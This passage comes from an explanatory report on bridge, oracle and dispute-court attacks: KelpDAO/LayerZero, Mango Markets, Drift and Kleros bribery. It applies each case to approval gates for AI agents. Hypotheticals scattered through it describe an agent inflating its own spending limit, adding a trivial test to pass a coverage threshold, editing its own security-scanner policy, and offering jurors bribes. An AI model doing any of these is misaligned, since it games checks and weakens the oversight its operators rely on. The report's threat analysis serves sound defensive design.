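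LayerZero changed its position three days later. In a post that began by apologising for its communications, LayerZero (2026) called it a mistake to let its attester serve alone for high-value transactions, adding, "We didn't police what our DVN was securing". (DVN is the company's abbreviation for an attester.) Ten days after that, LayerZero published its full incident report, which added in the company's favour that KelpDAO had once required two attesters and had itself reduced the number to one.

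These accounts are compatible, since KelpDAO could have lowered its protection to a level that LayerZero offered as a default and saw no reason to question. Either company could have prevented the theft, KelpDAO by keeping a second attester with its own data sources and LayerZero by refusing to be the only attester. Depositors relied on both. The setting was public on the blockchain before the attack, so Aave or any depositor could have looked it up. Ahmadvand and colleagues examined 29 bridge hacks that exploited a bridge's setup rather than a bug in its code, and in 21 of them the weakness was visible on the blockchain beforehand.

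### The repairs and the parties they rely on

LayerZero's attester no longer signs for any application that has it as the only required attester. Users of those applications must therefore trust a second attester, which the application chooses. They also rely on LayerZero to keep this rule, because its signing service enforces the rule and the contracts do not. An application can still use a single attester from another company.

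LayerZero is also raising its default to five required attesters where five are available, and to at least three elsewhere. An application that uses the defaults relies entirely on the LayerZero keyholders who set them. LayerZero plans to require seven of ten keyholders to approve a change, up from three of five. It also disclosed that one keyholder had once made a personal trade on the device used to sign these changes. The company therefore advises applications to choose their own settings instead of using the defaults, which moves the trust to each application's administrator. KelpDAO's administrator was an account controlled by a single key.

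LayerZero's attester now signs only when several data sources agree, and these must include outside providers and different hosting environments, which spreads trust over more companies. The developer credentials that the attackers used no longer give administrator-level access to the data servers, and more than one person must review any expansion of access rights. LayerZero is also writing a second version of its attester software and will require both versions to sign. This protects against a bug in one version, but LayerZero writes and operates both.

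KelpDAO switched from LayerZero to Chainlink, a competing provider, and Solv Protocol said it would move more than $700 million in tokenised bitcoin there too. KelpDAO's depositors now rely on Chainlink's operators, software and data sources. That may be an improvement, but the theft is evidence only about LayerZero's system.

Ahmadvand and colleagues favour a repair that doesn't depend on knowing which attester to trust. A contract can limit how much leaves in a given period, and someone can be authorised to stop it in an emergency. If the limit starts at allowance C₀ and refills at rate r, and defenders need time Δ to stop the contract, the loss cannot exceed C₀ + rΔ. With a $1 million allowance that refills at $1 million a day and a stop after one hour, the maximum loss is about $1.04 million.

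Such a tight limit would also delay honest customers who want to move more than it allows. The same paper's rating system gives its top score to limits of up to 5 percent of reserves per day, or about $54 million for KelpDAO. The thieves could have taken all of that if the whole day's allowance had been available at once. The limit also protects nothing if attackers can remove it, so users have to trust whoever can change it.

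### The arithmetic of independence

LayerZero says that with two required attesters, an attacker would have to compromise the signers, systems or data sources of both at the same time. The amount of protection depends on what the two attesters have in common.

If two attesters each have a 0.01 probability of signing a given false message and they fail independently, both sign it with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If a tenth of each attester's failures instead come from a cause that affects both, that cause makes both sign with probability 0.001. Their separate failures each have a probability of 0.009 and coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, or about eleven times the figure for independent attesters.

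Nearly all of that remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so more attesters barely reduce it. A third attester exposed to the same cause lowers the probability from 0.00108 to 0.00100, and a fourth and fifth don't change it at this precision. Halving the share of failures with a common cause, from a tenth to a twentieth, lowers the probability to 0.00059 with only two attesters. Developers who can pay for only one improvement would do better to move an attester to different data sources than to add a third that uses the same ones.

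Shared data sources are the most direct common cause. Two attesters that rent access to the same provider's servers will both sign a false message if those servers send them the same false data. Shared software has a similar effect. Both of LayerZero's altered servers ran the same program for reading the blockchain, and a bug in such a program could mislead every attester that uses it. AI models that serve as attesters can also share errors, even when different companies built them.

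Cloud providers are harder to keep separate. OpenZeppelin suggests pairing LayerZero's attester with one from another operator, such as Google Cloud. That would have stopped this theft if the second attester had read from different servers. But LayerZero's compromised servers were on Google's cloud, so a failure at Google might affect both attesters.

People with access to several systems are another common cause, and perhaps the easiest to miss. In its first statement, LayerZero described the two altered servers as independent, on separate clusters with no direct connection. The incident report adds that they were in different regions. Yet the attackers reached both after stealing one developer's session keys. At the Multichain bridge, a single party controlled the entire signing system. The Ronin bridge required five of nine signatures, and the attackers obtained five keys. Ahmadvand and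 colleagues catalogue 72 hacks. In 11 of them, attackers took enough keys to approve a release, and losses totaled about $1.1 billion. In only seven did attackers feed signers a forged event, as at KelpDAO.

The calculation also treats failures as accidents, but a thief chooses what to attack. With $1.07 billion in the contract, the thieves might well have been willing to spend another six weeks compromising a second attester. If the two attesters had nothing in common, the thieves would have roughly twice the work and would have to keep control of both at once. If one stolen login opened both, the second attester would add almost no protection.

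### More signatures, more refusals

Each required attester also adds a service that can be unavailable. LayerZero's software accepts a message only if every required attester signs the same data. The table keeps the 0.01 probability that an attester signs a false message and assumes that each attester is unavailable 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. Both rates are invented.

| Signatures required | False message accepted, independent attesters | False message accepted, a tenth of failures shared | Genuine message held up |
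|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1.0% |
| 2 of 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 930 | 2.0% |
| 3 of 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 | 3.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% |
| 2 of 3 | about 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 810 | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 990 | 0.001% |

LayerZero's new default of five out of five looks extremely safe in the second column, but if the attesters share a tenth of their failures, it is hardly safer than three out of five and delays nearly 5 percent of genuine messages. A rule that accepts any three of five tolerates two outages, and LayerZero's software supports this kind of rule. But outages can also have common causes. If all five attesters use one cloud provider, an outage there stops every message under either rule.

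The number of required signatures must also stay the same during an outage. If a gate normally needs two of three attesters but accepts one when the other two do not respond, an attacker can pass it by compromising one and flooding the other two with traffic. LayerZero's attester had this flaw in how it chose data sources. Now that several sources must agree, a similar flood should stop it from signing, which inconveniences customers but does much less damage than a theft.

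The Hub's deployment example uses a single attester for each fact, so it has the disadvantages of several attesters without the main benefit. At the table's rates, it would refuse about 3 percent of good requests because an attester was unavailable, and a build that fails only the security scan would get through once in 100 attempts. Requiring two attesters for each fact would reduce that to once in 10,000 if their failures were independent, or about once in 930 if they shared a tenth of their failures. The Hub would then need six signatures for every deployment and would refuse almost 6 percent of good requests.

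## Mango Markets and Drift: a price that was moved and a price feed that was replaced

In October 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of a token and then drained most of the deposits from Mango Markets, a lending and trading system. Unlike KelpDAO's attester, which signed a false statement, Mango's oracle had correctly reported the token's current price. In April 2026, thieves took more than twice as much from Drift, a similar system, after gaining the power to choose its oracles.

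Both systems let customers borrow against collateral. The governed action was a withdrawal, and the policy capped it based on the collateral's value at the oracle's price. If a system lends half the value of a token, a customer with 1,000 tokens can borrow $1,000 at an oracle price of $2 and $13,000 at a price of $26.

### How Eisenberg moved the price

Mango Markets ran on smart contracts and had its own token, MNGO. Avraham Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts there and put $5 million into each, according to a complaint summarised in Futures and Derivatives Law Report's *CFTC Alleges Manipulative Trading on a Decentralized Digital Asset Platform* (2023). One account then sold the other a large amount of perpetual futures on MNGO, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's notice *Avraham Eisenberg*. A perpetual future is a bet on a price with no closing date, and the buyer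 gains whatever the seller loses. By trading with himself, Eisenberg could build a large position without finding anyone else to bet against him. A price rise would wipe out the selling account, which held only $5 million.

Mango's oracle averaged the price of the MNGO token on three exchanges. On 11 October 2022, Eisenberg bought MNGO rapidly on all three. The reported price rose more than 13-fold in 30 minutes, according to the CFTC (2023), the US regulator of futures markets. The buying account showed a large gain, which Mango counted as collateral, and Eisenberg withdrew over $110 million. The SEC puts the sum at about $116 million.

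The $10 million in deposits was enough because each dollar of futures gains $12 when the price multiplies by 13. A position worth $9.2 million at the start would then show a gain of about $110 million. Eisenberg's position was probably larger, since lenders rarely count collateral at its full value.

Better attesters would not have prevented this, because ten honest oracles would have reported the same price and there would have been no dishonest attester to slash. An honest attester gives no protection against someone who can change the fact it reports. Manipulation is profitable when the gain from opening the gate exceeds the cost of changing the fact. That cost is what the attacker spends minus what they get back by reselling. Someone who buys $10 million of tokens and sells them for $4 million after the price falls back loses $6 million. The less people trade a token, the further a given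 purchase moves its price.

An AI agent can end up in Eisenberg's position unintentionally. Suppose a purchasing agent may pay up to the market price in a published index, and its own orders count towards that index. Each high bid then raises the agent's limit. Other facts are much harder for an agent to change. Trading can't renew a doctor's licence, so the prescribing example from the Zero-Trust Action Hub has little exposure to this attack.

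### The criminal case

A New York jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice called it its first case of open-market manipulation in cryptocurrency. On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, vacated the two commodities convictions and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). He vacated the commodities convictions for improper venue, because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and prosecutors had not tied the offences closely enough to New York. Only the wire fraud ruling depended on whether Eisenberg had deceived anyone.

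The prosecutors argued that by pressing Mango's "borrow" button, Eisenberg implied that his collateral was valuable and that he would repay. Subramanian rejected both points, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that it required users to promise repayment. On the collateral, Subramanian wrote that "the platform automatically measured the actual value", so Eisenberg had not misrepresented it. The oracle therefore helped the defence, because Mango took the price from it and did not require the borrower to state anything.

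Even before blockchains, traders could manipulate an open market purely by trading, and prosecutors have tried to treat such trades as implied false statements. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) counts the Eisenberg ruling among three recent decisions that show how hard it is to prosecute manipulation this way.

The prosecutors appealed the acquittal and filed their brief on 22 December 2025. They argue that "borrow" plainly implies repayment, and that Mango told borrowers in its user guide to pay interest and keep their accounts solvent until they repaid. They also compare Mango's algorithm to the software banks use to approve loans, and point out that people could change or pause the algorithm, as they did in response to Eisenberg. The appeal appears undecided.

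Whatever the outcome, the ruling gives anyone who runs a gate a reason to write terms of use. If those terms require a supplier to declare that it has not influenced the facts an attester will report, a manipulative supplier has to lie to get paid. That would be more useful to a company that knows its suppliers than to a platform with anonymous customers.

### Pushing the price of Bitcoin

MNGO was thinly traded, but Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found evidence that traders also moved the price of Bitcoin, which is heavily traded, though by far less and for seconds at a time. They studied a contract on Polymarket, a blockchain-based market where people bet on future events. The contract paid $1 if Bitcoin's price was at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start, and nothing otherwise. An oracle run by Chainlink supplied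 both prices.

Bitcoin typically moves less than a tenth of a percent in five minutes, so a small push can decide a close contest. Eisenberg needed a 13-fold rise because his loan grew with the price, but a much smaller change is enough to cross a fixed threshold when the value is already close to it. The Hub's rule on test coverage has the same weakness, since an agent with 79.9 percent coverage can get past 80 by adding one trivial test.

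The contract launched on 12 February 2026, so the researchers could compare trading before and after. On Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, the imbalance between buying and selling in the final ten seconds rose by about 50 percent from its level before Polymarket's short-term contracts existed. The increase was nearly four times as large when the bet was close to even. Part of the price movement then reversed within ten seconds, whereas a change caused by real news would have lasted longer.

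Dai and colleagues labelled a period manipulated if its final burst of one-sided trading, measured relative to the period's usual trading, was in the top tenth of all periods, which came to 1,613 of 16,073. In some manipulated periods, the burst went against a side that the market had given at least a 90 percent chance ten seconds before the end. That side lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for favourites in normal periods.

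That figure alone does not prove manipulation, because a burst of trading on real news could also overturn a result, but the quick reversals make news a poor explanation. Firms selling the contracts could also have traded Bitcoin to protect themselves from losses. But when the outcome is almost certain, the contract's value barely responds to Bitcoin's price, so these firms would have little reason to do so.

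The study's profit figures are less reliable. It identifies 821 of about 243,000 accounts as manipulators and estimates that they made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods over eight weeks. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in those periods. An account counted as a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated periods and made at least $2,000 in them, a rule that will also include some lucky traders. The same accounts broke even in normal periods, but this doesn't show that they were manipulators, because lucky traders would also have broken even then.

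### Averages, pooled markets and caps

Polymarket changed the contract after the study appeared. Since 14 August 2026 it has settled on the average price over 60 seconds, so a push in the final ten seconds moves the result only a sixth as far as before. Bursts against a favourite with at least a 90 percent chance succeeded 27 percent of the time in the 79 days before the change and 2.5 percent in an equally long period afterwards, close to the 2.0 percent in normal periods. The extra one-sided trading in close contests also disappeared. Traders stopped making the pushes where they were no longer profitable, which is perhaps the best evidence that the pushes were deliberate.

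A longer contract helps for a different reason. In Dai and colleagues' model, a push can decide the result only if earlier buy and sell orders have nearly cancelled out, which is less likely after more orders. If one order in five comes from a trader who knows where the price is heading and the rest are random, buys and sells are exactly balanced 48 percent of the time after two orders, 20 percent after ten and 12 percent after twenty. At the end of Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts, one-sided trading on Binance rose by only about 7 percent, with no detectable reversal. A lender cannot use this method directly, because a borrower can choose when to ask for the loan.

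A lender can average the price over time, but a 60-second average would not have stopped Eisenberg, who had 30 minutes. With a 24-hour average, a price that jumps to 13 times its normal level for half an hour raises the average by only 25 percent. But a long average is slow to register a real fall. If a token drops from $1 to 50 cents, its 24-hour average an hour later is still 98 cents, so a borrower could deposit tokens worth 50 cents each and have them counted as collateral worth 98.

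Taking prices from several markets helps if an attacker can't afford to move them together. Mango used three exchanges, and Eisenberg bought on all three. An attacker can shift the average of three prices through one exchange, whereas the median changes only if at least two of them move. But markets influence one another, because when Bitcoin gets more expensive on one exchange, traders buy it elsewhere and sell it there until the gap closes. Polymarket's oracle combined many exchanges, yet the price on Binance usually stayed within about 0.025 percent of the oracle's. A manipulator who moved the price on Binance could therefore move it on the other exchanges without doing anything more. The lender's protection depends on how much money it takes to move all the linked markets, and adding a small exchange hardly increases that amount.

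A cap on lending against a token limits how much an attacker can gain by moving its price. If moving the price costs $6 million and the system will lend at most $5 million against the token, the attack loses money. The cap must cover all borrowers together, because an attacker can get around a per-account limit with Sybil identities. But early borrowers can use up a shared cap and leave nothing for later ones. The cap also has to be low enough for quiet hours, when moving a price costs less. In the Bitcoin study, 44 percent of the manipulated periods fell on weekends, compared with 27 percent of the normal ones. And if three lenders use the same price and each sets a $5 million cap, moving that price once can still allow $15 million in loans.

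### Drift: gaining the power to choose an attester

Drift offered trading and lending on the Solana blockchain. A five-member Security Council administered it and controlled the choice of oracles, the collateral rules and the withdrawal limits. Any two members could approve a change, and it took effect immediately.

By February 2026 the attackers were talking with Drift contributors and sharing links to tools they claimed to be building, according to Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol*. The blockchain records the last three weeks of their preparation. On 11 March 2026 the attackers withdrew 10 ether, worth roughly $21,000, and used it to create a token called CarbonVote, according to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026). They then traded the token back and forth to produce a price history near $1. The market behind that price held only about $500, according to Four Pillars, a blockchain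 research firm.

Meanwhile, the attacker was collecting approvals from council members. A signed Solana transaction normally expires after about a minute, but a feature called a durable nonce keeps it valid indefinitely. By 23 March the attacker appeared to have signatures from two of the five members. A planned change to the council on 27 March made those signatures useless, and by 30 March the attacker had replaced them.

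Accounts differ on how the attackers got the signatures. BlockSec and Four Pillars believe that misleading requests tricked the members into signing. Nexus Mutual reports that the attackers obtained the signatures through malware on at least two contributors' devices. Both could be true, since malware can change what a signer sees on screen. If that happened here, reading the requests more carefully would not have been enough.

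At about 16:05 UTC on 1 April, the attacker became Drift's administrator by submitting two transactions that the members had signed in advance. The attacker then used one more transaction to list CarbonVote as collateral, give it the highest collateral weighting and raise the withdrawal limits on five other assets to about 500 trillion. The attacker deposited about 785 million CarbonVote tokens and made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes. BlockSec puts the loss at $285.3 million.

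BlockSec writes that the attacker "switched" Drift to a new oracle, which suggests that the attacker replaced an existing price feed. But Four Pillars examined the transactions in more detail and found that the attacker had assigned CarbonVote a feed under its own control when listing the token. Blockaid, a security company, also says that the attacker controlled the feed and that it drew on the faked trading history. On this account, the attacker did not need to change the feeds for Bitcoin or any other established asset. The feed may even have reported accurately that CarbonVote last traded near $1. An honest oracle reading the same $500 market could have reported a similar price, so the decisive power was the ability to accept the token and its feed.

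### Why the administrator outranks every attester

A dishonest Bitcoin feed on Drift could have misreported one price, but the damage would have depended on how much Bitcoin the attacker could deposit, how much Drift would lend against it and how much they could withdraw at once. The administrator could change all three limits. It could also add its own attester, so an attacker with the administrator's powers did not need to corrupt the existing ones.

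The cost of corruption for the whole gate is therefore the cost of the cheapest attack. Suppose it would cost $30 million to corrupt enough attesters, $6 million to move the price and $500,000 to deceive two administrators. An attacker could then get through the gate for $500,000, and doubling the number of attesters would not change that. KelpDAO's administrator had similar power when it reduced the number of required attesters from two to one.

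Organisations that use AI agents face the same problem if an agent can edit the gate's settings. A coding agent might have access to the file that lists accepted security scanners, and could add its own scanner or remove the scan from the policy. Requiring a person to approve the change helps only if that person sees the change itself. Someone who approves it based on the agent's summary is in much the same position as Drift's signers.

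### Delays, higher thresholds and expiring approvals

Four Pillars proposes a delay of at least 48 hours before major changes take effect. At Drift, this would have made the transfer of control visible two days before the attacker could use it. Drift's first public warning came about two hours after the attack began, so a delay of half an hour might have achieved little. Even a longer delay helps only if somebody is watching for changes and somebody has the power to cancel them, so trust moves to those people.

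A delay can also obstruct urgent repairs, and 48 hours is a long time to keep using an oracle that reports false prices. One solution is to let administrators pause loans or lower limits immediately, but make them wait before adding an oracle or raising a limit. An attacker who took over the council would then have to wait before draining the system's funds, though they could still halt the system immediately.

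Higher thresholds and expiring approvals work best together. If approvals never expire, an attacker can collect one signature in March and another in May, and each signer has to make a mistake only once. Expiry means that enough signers must make a mistake at about the same time. The table assumes that each of five signers has an independent 5 percent chance each week of approving a malicious change, which is an invented rate, and that the attacker keeps trying for ten weeks.

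| Approvals required | Chance of success if approvals never expire | Chance of success if approvals expire each week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 67% | 20% |
| 3 of 5 | 32% | 1.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.8% | 0.03% |

At these rates, making approvals expire helps more than requiring a third signature, and doing both reduces an attacker's chance of success from 67 percent to about 1 percent. The benefit would be smaller if the signers' mistakes had a common cause, such as an approval app that showed all of them the same false description. A weekly expiry also does little to stop an attacker who can deceive several members on one day. The Drift attacker needed only three days to replace the signatures it had lost. Higher thresholds also make legitimate changes harder to approve, since two unavailable members can block every change when four of five must sign.

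Four Pillars also suggests writing a limit into the program so that a newly listed token can never start with the highest collateral weighting. With that limit, a deceived council could not have given CarbonVote full value on its first day. Like a bridge's withdrawal limit, it offers no protection if the same two council members can replace the program.

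## Kleros: paying jurors to agree with the majority

The contracts at KelpDAO, Mango Markets and Drift acted on attestations before anyone could dispute them. Kleros, which has run on Ethereum since 2019, settles disputes before a contract moves the money. The governed action is usually a payment, and the attestation is a ruling by randomly chosen jurors. Its program cannot check whether the ruling is true, so it pays the jurors who vote with the majority and fines the rest. Kleros's designers hope that jurors will vote for the truth because each expects the others to do so.

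### From focal points to SchellingCoin

*Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) traces the idea to the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York the next day if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Any other place would work as well if both people went there, but each expects the other to think of Grand Central. Schelling called such an answer a focal point.

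Buterin (2014), in *SchellingCoin*, applied this to oracles. He argued that the truth is the strongest focal point because people questioned separately can agree on it far more easily than on a particular lie. In his design, participants submit sealed reports of the price of ether in dollars, then reveal them. The program sorts the answers and pays everyone whose figure falls in the middle half.

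Buterin saw that anyone with more than half the votes could set the price. He also noticed that a participant with 1 percent of the votes could announce a false price and offer a tiny payment to everyone who reported it, which in theory would make that price the better focal point. He dismissed this as absurd in practice, because people do not reason that far and would struggle to coordinate on a false price. Ten months later he published a bribery scheme that is much harder to dismiss.

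### How a case works

Lesaege and colleagues give the example of Alice, a French entrepreneur who hires Bob, a programmer in Guatemala, to build a website. A smart contract holds Bob's payment. Alice complains about the quality of the work, Bob disagrees, and Alice sends the dispute to Kleros.

Prospective jurors stake Kleros's token, PNK, in a court that suits their skills, such as the one for website quality. The program draws three jurors at random, with each person's chance proportional to their stake. Someone drawn twice gets two votes. Because the draw is weighted by tokens, splitting a stake across several accounts (a Sybil attack) brings no extra votes on average.

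In courts with hidden voting, each juror first submits a fingerprint computed from their vote, a secret random number and their account address. After voting closes, they reveal the vote and the number, and the program checks that these match the fingerprint. Jurors therefore cannot change their votes after seeing the others, and including the address stops them from copying each other's fingerprints.

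The program then takes part of the stake of every juror who voted for the losing side and divides it among the winners, along with the fees. A proposal for a Kleros "Oracle Court", published on Goverland, sets a minimum stake of 7,400 PNK, half of it at risk, and a fee of 0.02 ether per juror. If the panel splits two to one, the juror in the minority loses 3,700 PNK. The other two get 1,850 PNK and 0.03 ether each.

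The penalty is meant to stop jurors from guessing. Let f be the fee per juror, D the penalty, e the cost of studying the case and M the number of jurors. A juror who studies the case picks the winning answer with probability p, and one who guesses picks it with probability t. If the other jurors all study the case, Lesaege and colleagues calculate these average returns:

- Studying: (f + D)(1 − (1 − p)^M) − D − e
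- Guessing: (t/p)(f + D)(1 − (1 − p)^M) − D

Suppose three jurors each earn a $10 fee, studying takes effort worth $5, p is 90 percent and t is 60 percent. With a $10 penalty, a juror who studies gains $4.98 on average and one who guesses gains $3.32, so jurors in a hurry will be tempted to guess. With a $30 penalty, a juror who studies still gains $4.96 on average, but one who guesses loses $3.36. In both formulas, p is the chance of picking the winning answer. This equals the chance of being right only if the correct answer wins.

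### What appeals add

The losing party can appeal to a new panel with twice as many jurors plus one, so a case that starts with 3 jurors goes to 7, then 15, then 31. After a certain number of appeals, the case moves to a broader court with more jurors to draw from, and finally to the General Court, which has its own maximum panel size. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026) describes a similar system for the Solana blockchain that stops at 31 jurors.

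Kleros pays every panel according to the final ruling. A juror on the first panel should therefore vote for the answer they expect the last panel to choose, even if the other two jurors disagree. If a later panel agrees with that juror, the juror collects all the first-round fees and the deposits the other two lost. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect.

Appeals also make bribery more expensive. In Schuh's example, each juror in a $2,000 dispute works for a $5 fee and risks 200 units of collateral, here taken to be dollars. A briber who covers both must offer at least $205 per seat. If the victim appeals every bad ruling, the briber has to win a majority on each panel.

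| Panel | Seats needed for a majority | Total seats bribed so far | Minimum total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 jurors | 2 | 2 | $410 |
| 7 jurors | 4 | 6 | $1,230 |
| 15 jurors | 8 | 14 | $2,870 |
| 31 jurors | 16 | 30 | $6,150 |

The bribe is a bargain if the case ends with the first panel and a loss if it reaches the third. But a briber could save money by appealing each honest ruling and bribing only the last panel. That would cost $3,280 for 16 seats, plus at most $280 in unrecovered appeal costs.

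The protection also depends on the victim's willingness to appeal. Under Schuh's rules, three appeals would require $545, of which $265 is a refundable bond. Someone owed $2,000 might pay that, but someone owed $200 would not. Schuh adds that a briber can pay the victim to let the deadline pass. Some contracts that use Kleros require both sides to fund an appeal, and a side that fails to do so loses by default. Outsiders can fund a party they think will win, in return for a share of the other side's deposit, so a litigant who can't afford to appeal depends on strangers thinking the case is worth funding.

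A larger panel is more accurate only if its jurors are each right more than half the time. If each juror is independently right 70 percent of the time, a panel of three is right 78 percent of the time and a panel of 31 is right 99 percent. If the evidence is misleading and each juror is right only 40 percent of the time, a panel of three is right 35 percent of the time and a panel of 31 only 13 percent.

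Cases with more than two options are easier to capture, because Kleros chooses the option with the most votes even if most jurors voted for something else. Suppose four of seven jurors want to give Bob more time, but two vote for seven days and two for eight. If the other three are bribed to vote for Alice, she wins.

### The P plus epsilon bribe

The $205 per seat assumes that the briber compensates jurors for a penalty they expect to suffer. But if the bribe works, those jurors are in the majority and suffer no penalty. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe devised by Andrew Miller that exploits this. Jurors earn P for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The briber promises P plus a small amount, epsilon, to anyone who votes for the false answer and ends up in the minority. The table uses $10 for P and $1 for epsilon.

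| A juror's vote | The majority votes for the truth | The majority votes for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | $10 | $0 |
| False answer, no bribe | $0 | $10 |
| False answer, with the bribe on offer | $11 | $10 |

With the bribe on offer, a juror who votes falsely earns $1 more if the others vote truthfully and $10 more if they don't, so every juror who cares only about money votes falsely. The false answer wins, and the briber pays nothing because the promise covered only jurors who lost. The jurors don't have to believe that the bribe will succeed, since the briber bears the risk of failure.

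If jurors in the minority are also penalized, the briber has to promise more, but the result is the same. With a $30 penalty, the briber must promise each juror $41 instead of $11. On a panel of 31, at most 15 jurors can vote falsely and still be in the minority, so the briber has to set aside $615 but gets it back if the attack works.

The bribe works only if jurors hear about the offer, believe it and put the money ahead of honesty. A smart contract can make the promise believable by holding the money. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) describes three working contracts that do this, though they are built to bribe the operators who maintain Ethereum rather than jurors. Hidden voting does little to prevent bribery, because the jurors reveal their votes before the briber has to pay. Buterin's table also assumes that the current vote decides who gets the reward,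 which is not true in Kleros if somebody appeals.

Appeals are Kleros's main defence. Suppose a panel of three has a $10 fee and a $30 penalty per juror, and two jurors accept the bribe. If the third expects an appeal to overturn the false ruling, voting truthfully earns them $90 (all three fees plus the other two jurors' penalties), while voting falsely loses them $30. The briber would have to promise this juror more than $120, compared with $40 if the other two were honest, and would then face a larger panel on appeal.

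Buterin had already found a weakness in a similar scheme, in which each round of voting decides who earned the reward in the round before. Jurors who expect a distant round to be corrupt have a reason to vote with it from the start. In Kleros, jurors on the last panel have no later panel to vindicate them, so the simple table applies to them again. The appeals are reliable only to the extent that jurors trust that last panel.

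Lesaege and colleagues also cite a counter-strategy that Buterin discussed, in which jurors accept the bribe with a fixed probability. If 60 percent vote for the truth and 40 percent for the false answer, the truth wins and the minority collects the briber's money. But Buterin pointed out that if the bribe is large enough, each juror earns more by always voting falsely, so the strategy fails unless something commits jurors to following it.

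The remaining defences are partly economic. The briber has to lock up money that could have earned a return elsewhere, though perhaps only for a few days. A corrupt General Court would also reduce the value of PNK, and Lesaege and colleagues argue that a bribe would have to make up for that loss. This should deter large holders, but a juror with a small stake would suffer the loss anyway if others took the bribe, and so has little reason to refuse it. Kleros also instructs appeal jurors to look for signs of bribery, including this kind, but that helps only if some of them follow the instruction when doing so costs them money.

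### Doges on Trial

Kleros tested its jurors in 2018 with a game called Doges on Trial. Players submitted pictures of the "doge", a Shiba Inu dog popular on the internet, to a list. Anyone could challenge a picture that did not belong there, and jurors decided the challenges. According to CoinDesk's *Plz No Cat* (2018), the aim was to see whether anyone could get a picture of a cat past them.

Kleros' *Doges on Trial* records that by 23 October 2018, players had submitted 1,035 images and disputed 135. Jurors cast 905 votes for about 0.01 ether each. Counting appeals separately, 155 of 189 panels (82 percent) were unanimous. In a typical session, about 18 accounts had staked tokens, and the largest held a median 32 percent of the total. A juror with that share would have held a majority of the votes on about 24 percent of three-vote panels but on fewer than 2 percent of 31-vote panels.

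About 70 percent of votes were for "not doge", but Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* estimates that a program that guessed "not doge" every time would have lost 48.9 more deposits than it gained. Jurors win no deposits when the vote is unanimous, so the program would have gained little from easy cases and lost heavily on the others.

The pilot also included P plus epsilon bribes, and Kleros concluded that the jurors showed "a fair amount of resistance". That is encouraging, but only 49 accounts staked tokens in the pilot, and they decided which dog pictures belonged on a list. Jurors might behave differently if the ruling controlled a million-dollar payment.

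The court's written policy asked only whether an image contained a doge, and 11 of the disputed images showed both a Shiba Inu and a cat. Jurors accepted two of them in early August but rejected the other nine, and most of the later rejections were unanimous. The jurors had settled on an answer that each could expect from the others, but it was wrong on a literal reading of the policy.

Hochgürtel, in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, calls such agreements "phony focal points". If jurors believe that most of the panel shares a prejudice or a mistake, the rewards encourage them to vote in line with it. Hochgürtel also argues that most disputes have no focal point, because the parties would have settled if the right answer were obvious. The pilot is some evidence against this claim, since its jurors agreed unanimously on most of the images that players had disputed. The objection has more force for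 harder questions, such as whether Alice's website is good enough, than for whether a picture shows a dog.

One player got a cat onto the list and claimed the 50-ether prize. Kleros considered the entry invalid, and the dispute went to Kleros's own court, where Kleros won, according to LexDAO's *The Case of the 50 ETH Doge*. The jurors may well have been right, but they had the final say on a claim against Kleros while holding stakes in Kleros's token.

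### The record since then

*Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) reports more than 1,500 disputes by March 2023. Many concern lists of tokens and blockchain addresses. The court for such lists had handled 508 disputes by the end of 2025, 235 of them that year, according to Kleros (2026). The financial technology company Lemon had sent it nearly 120 cases. In Argentina, a pilot backed by the Mendoza Supreme Court produced three official cases, and a consumer protection office in the city of Junín resolved nearly 15.

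Case counts do not show how often the jurors were right. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had measured Kleros's error rate, so whether its focal point is the truth "remains conjecture". Unanimity does not prove that jurors were right either, as the dog-and-cat pictures show. To measure the error rate, somebody would have to decide a sample of the same cases by a more reliable method and compare the results.

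There is also evidence that some jurors do not decide independently. Some Kleros courts don't hide votes, and in 2025 the busiest court showed them as jurors cast them. *KIP-87*, a 2026 proposal to Kleros's token holders, reports that jurors there were reacting to earlier votes instead of forming their own judgement. Appeal panels then tended to follow the resulting unanimous ruling. The proposal gives no figures, and Kleros had found no clear sign of copying in Doges on Trial, where 11 of 35 losing votes came after the majority had formed, compared with about 13 expected by chance. But if two jurors on a panel of three copy the first, the panel is no more reliable than one person. The proposal would create a parallel court with hidden votes, because Kleros cannot switch an existing court to hidden voting.

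In the proposed court, the periods for evidence, voting and appeal take about nine days for a single round. An AI agent's gate could use such a court for a payment that can wait, such as a supplier's invoice when the buyer and the warehouse disagree about a delivery, but it would be too slow for an urgent software fix. The jurors would see only the evidence the parties submit, so a forged delivery receipt could mislead all 31 of them. An agent with access to money could offer the P plus epsilon bribe as easily as a person could, since the offer requires only a short program and a deposit.

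### Augur's split and the final reviewer

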